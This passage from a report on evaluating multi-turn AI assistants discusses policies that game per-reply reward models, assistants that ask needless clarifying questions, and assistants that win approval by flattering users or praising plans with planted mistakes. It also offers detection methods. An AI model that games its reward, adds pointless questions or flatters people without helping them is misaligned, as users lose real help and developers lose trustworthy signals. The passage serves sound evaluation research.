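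This shows that practising on whole conversations doesn't prevent gaming when the reward still comes from individual replies. The experiment didn't use a reward model that scores finished conversations, so it leaves open whether such a model would be harder to game.

Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known habits. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the new policy exploited mostly different habits.

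A simpler remedy is to stop training when the independent score peaks. That would have kept the model that scored 3.69, so the penalties' benefit is fairly measured by the 0.23-point difference between the two peaks. The main judge in these tests, GLM 5.2, had also proposed the penalties and simulated the patients. Two other AI judges rated the same conversations and found a similar advantage, but no clinicians or patients assessed the trained counsellors.

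Developers can look for reward gaming without knowing which habits to expect. They can count common openings, closings and phrases across unrelated conversations at several points in training, then read the conversations whose reward rose most. If a phrase spreads across many unrelated conversations while independent scores stall, that is a strong sign of gaming.

### Early gains, late losses and needless questions

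A model can beat another on the first turn by giving a confident itinerary, then lose over the whole conversation because the dates were wrong. This failure shows up as a win rate that starts above 50% and falls below it in later turns. A drop in the model's own success rate is weaker evidence of this failure, because later turns are often harder. In *ToolTurns*, every assistant did worse on both follow-up requests than on the initial one.

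Testing with an easy simulated user can hide this failure. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with a fine-tuned simulated user, scores fell in longer conversations, and the assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind the one trained with the fine-tuned user. When they tested with the role-playing user instead, the gap between the two assistants hardly changed with conversation length.

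Late turns also have fewer conversations. If only 200 of 500 pairs reach the fifth turn, the margin of error grows from 4.4 to 6.9 points. Those pairs also aren't a random sample, because users who got what they wanted or gave up have already left. The developer should keep all 500 pairs in the calculation and carry forward the final state of any conversation that has ended.

Training for later turns can also make an assistant ask too many questions. CollabLLM, for example, tends to ask questions even when a request is clear. Suppose 20% of trip requests lack dates and a budget, and asking improves those conversations by 2.3 points. If a needless question lowers the score by 0.6 points in the other 80%, always asking gains an average of 0.46 points per request and loses 0.48, a net loss of 0.02. A test made up only of vague requests would not show this loss.

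The developer should measure how often the assistant asks questions about requests that are already complete, how many questions it asks at once, and whether its next reply uses the answers. The developer should also have some of the simulated users lose patience and leave.

### Approval without better results

A policy can also win approval by pleasing users instead of helping them. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues told an assistant to adapt to signs of the customer's personality. AI judges predicted that customers would prefer the adaptive assistant in 60% of pairs and the ordinary one in 35%, but rated the adaptive one less truthful. This effect came from a prompt, and training that rewards approval could strengthen it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users who agree with the assistant's mistakes let the policy earn approval without completing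 the task.

Users' reports and automatic checks can disagree sharply. In Zhou and colleagues' study, users judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and judged 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the check, which accepts only one final state of the database. Some users may also have missed errors, so a developer should read a sample of the disagreements before trusting either measure.

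Planted mistakes provide a more direct test. A simulated traveller could insist that a museum opens on Mondays when it doesn't, or propose a budget that can't cover the trip. An assistant that has learned to please will praise the plan instead of correcting it. The developer can also reuse two earlier checks, asking people what they want before and after the conversation to detect steering, and having them rate the assistant again after the trip to detect short-lived approval.
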